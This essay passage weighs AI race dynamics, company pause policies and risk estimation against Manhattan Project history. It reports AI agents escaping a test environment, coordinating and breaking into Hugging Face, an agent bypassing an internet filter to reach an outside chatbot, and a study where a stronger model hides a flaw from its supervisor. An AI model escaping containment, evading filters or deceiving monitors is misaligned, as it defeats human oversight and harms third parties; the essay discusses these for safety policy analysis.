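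They concede that "consistency is not proof." A company that rewrites its safety policy may be drifting or learning, and they suggest looking at what prompted the change. A company that is learning would revise its rules after new findings about safety, while one that is drifting would relax them in response to competition.

By that test, a change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looks like drift. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The decision to pause, which had depended only on the danger, now also depends on Anthropic's competitive position.

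The events of that summer are harder to classify. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

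Barkett and colleagues cite the break-in as a sign that their concern is no longer hypothetical. The break-in shows that OpenAI's containment and monitoring failed, but they offer no evidence that staff had taken a safety shortcut.

OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, an agent in training got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training much more broadly (Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the next version of Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions in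 internal tests (Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks that summer, even though it had dropped its general pledge. One would expect these pauses from companies that are learning. NASA's managers, by contrast, kept waiving their own launch constraint on the shuttle's O-rings. But the AI companies decided for themselves when to stop and when it was safe to resume, so the concern about independent oversight remains.

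Companies may also copy each other's caution. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would match that promise, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

The US government refused to slow down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). His government did accept some precautions, including the agreement with China to set up that channel. On 29 September he and six technology companies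 also signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force," as Gizmodo reported that month.

### Can anyone calculate the risk of losing control?

Before the Trinity test, physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks AI companies should have to do something similar for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by rigorously calculating the probability of losing control of it (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article stored by News Sniffer). *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant," after Arthur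 Compton.

AI researchers have no equation like the one the physicists used for the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues instead had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, the stronger model hid a flaw in a computer program and the weaker one tried to find it. The researchers then estimated the chance that people could control a strong model through a chain of AI supervisors, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. When the strongest model was 400 points ahead of the first supervisor on a chess-style rating scale, the estimate ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the game.

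These results are useful for comparing ways of supervising AI, but they are not the odds of losing control of a real system. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They note that US regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such records for superintelligence.

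A rough estimate could still be worth publishing. If one company put the risk at 1% and another at 20%, outsiders could ask which assumptions explained the difference. But a company that wants to release a product has a motive to arrive at a low number, so someone independent would have to check it.

Someone would also have to decide what number was low enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think the companies should not make that decision. They cite Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered about equal to the risk of everyday life.

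Khlaaf and Myers West point out that engineers developed such safety limits during an arms race, whereas AI developers now cite a supposed race with China as a reason to abandon them. They also regard warnings about human extinction as speculative, and would rather hold military AI to existing safety standards. They portray the Cold War too favorably, because officials in Nevada and at Hanford often withheld information the public needed to accept or reject a risk. But they are right that a government can set safety limits while competing with a rival.

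### Where the comparison is weakest

Ord hoped that AI would avoid the arms-race pressures of the 1940s, because the world was not on the brink of total war and companies might do much of the work. That now looks less likely, because in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

Private AI development has at least been more open than the Manhattan Project. Joseph Rotblat had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. In July 2026, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI, as Democracy Now! reported.

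A trained AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb, because it is a large file of numbers that a thief could duplicate at almost no cost. Governments cannot control these files the way they control uranium. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced computer chips instead, since only a few companies can make them, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material. A company that has the only copy of a model can withdraw it if something goes wrong, much as health officials can suspend a vaccine, but it cannot do so after the file leaks.

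Another difference is that AI may have large civilian benefits. Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car (*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Hardly any passenger would agree. But AI might offer new medicines and much else, so we could lose far more than five minutes by delaying it.

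The break-even test gives a sense of scale. About 5 million people die worldwide each month. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. Delaying it by a month would still save more lives on average if the delay lowered the chance of killing all 8.2 billion people by more than

5 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.06%

or about 1 in 1,600. Someone who thinks the total risk is smaller than that should not wait even a month on these assumptions. Someone who thinks it is several percent should be willing to wait much longer, provided that the delay really makes AI safer.

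### Is falling behind the greater danger?

A delay may not make anyone safer if a less careful rival carries on. Suppose that a company's AI would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if the company hurried and a 3% chance if it took six more months. Its rival's AI would have a 10% chance. If the company hurries, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

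If waiting reduced the company's chance of finishing first to 50%, the overall risk would rise to 6.5%. If the chance fell only to 70%, the risk would drop to about 5%. This is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's new policy, because a company with a large lead can pause and still be likely to finish first, while one without a lead may only increase the risk by pausing.

Countries might lose even more by falling behind in AI. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, and that the first country to have it could dominate the world. Anyone who expects an authoritarian government to misuse that power has a strong reason to want a democracy to develop superintelligence first.

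Rendall and colleagues reply that racing does not guarantee winning. The fear of losing might also lead a country to start a war before its rival pulled ahead. And if nobody can control superintelligence, coming first will not protect the winner. They add that others question how decisive the advantage would be. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even against superintelligence.

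Rendall and colleagues also write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could repeat the mistake of the missile gap. But China could change course, and American officials have underestimated a rival before.

The company also assumes that its haste won't affect its rival. If the rival cut corners in response and its risk rose from 10% to 14%, the overall risk of hurrying would be 6.8%, which is higher than the risk of waiting even in the less favourable case. So it matters whether competitors actually copy each other's shortcuts.

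Another plan is to race ahead and then use the lead to work on safety. According to Hatz, Ord rejects this plan because Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos despite its tight security. If AI secrets leaked as quickly, rivals would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety work.

Both sides could do better by slowing down together. In the example, if six more months also cut the rival's risk from 10% to 8%, and the company kept its 80% chance of finishing first, the overall risk would fall to 4%. But it would be hard to check that nobody cheats. Some researchers in Hatz's review think inspectors could do this by tracking chips, while others doubt that anyone could monitor AI as reliably as nuclear weapons.

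A company that discovers one of its AI agents has escaped can warn other companies the same day without giving up its lead, whatever its rivals do.
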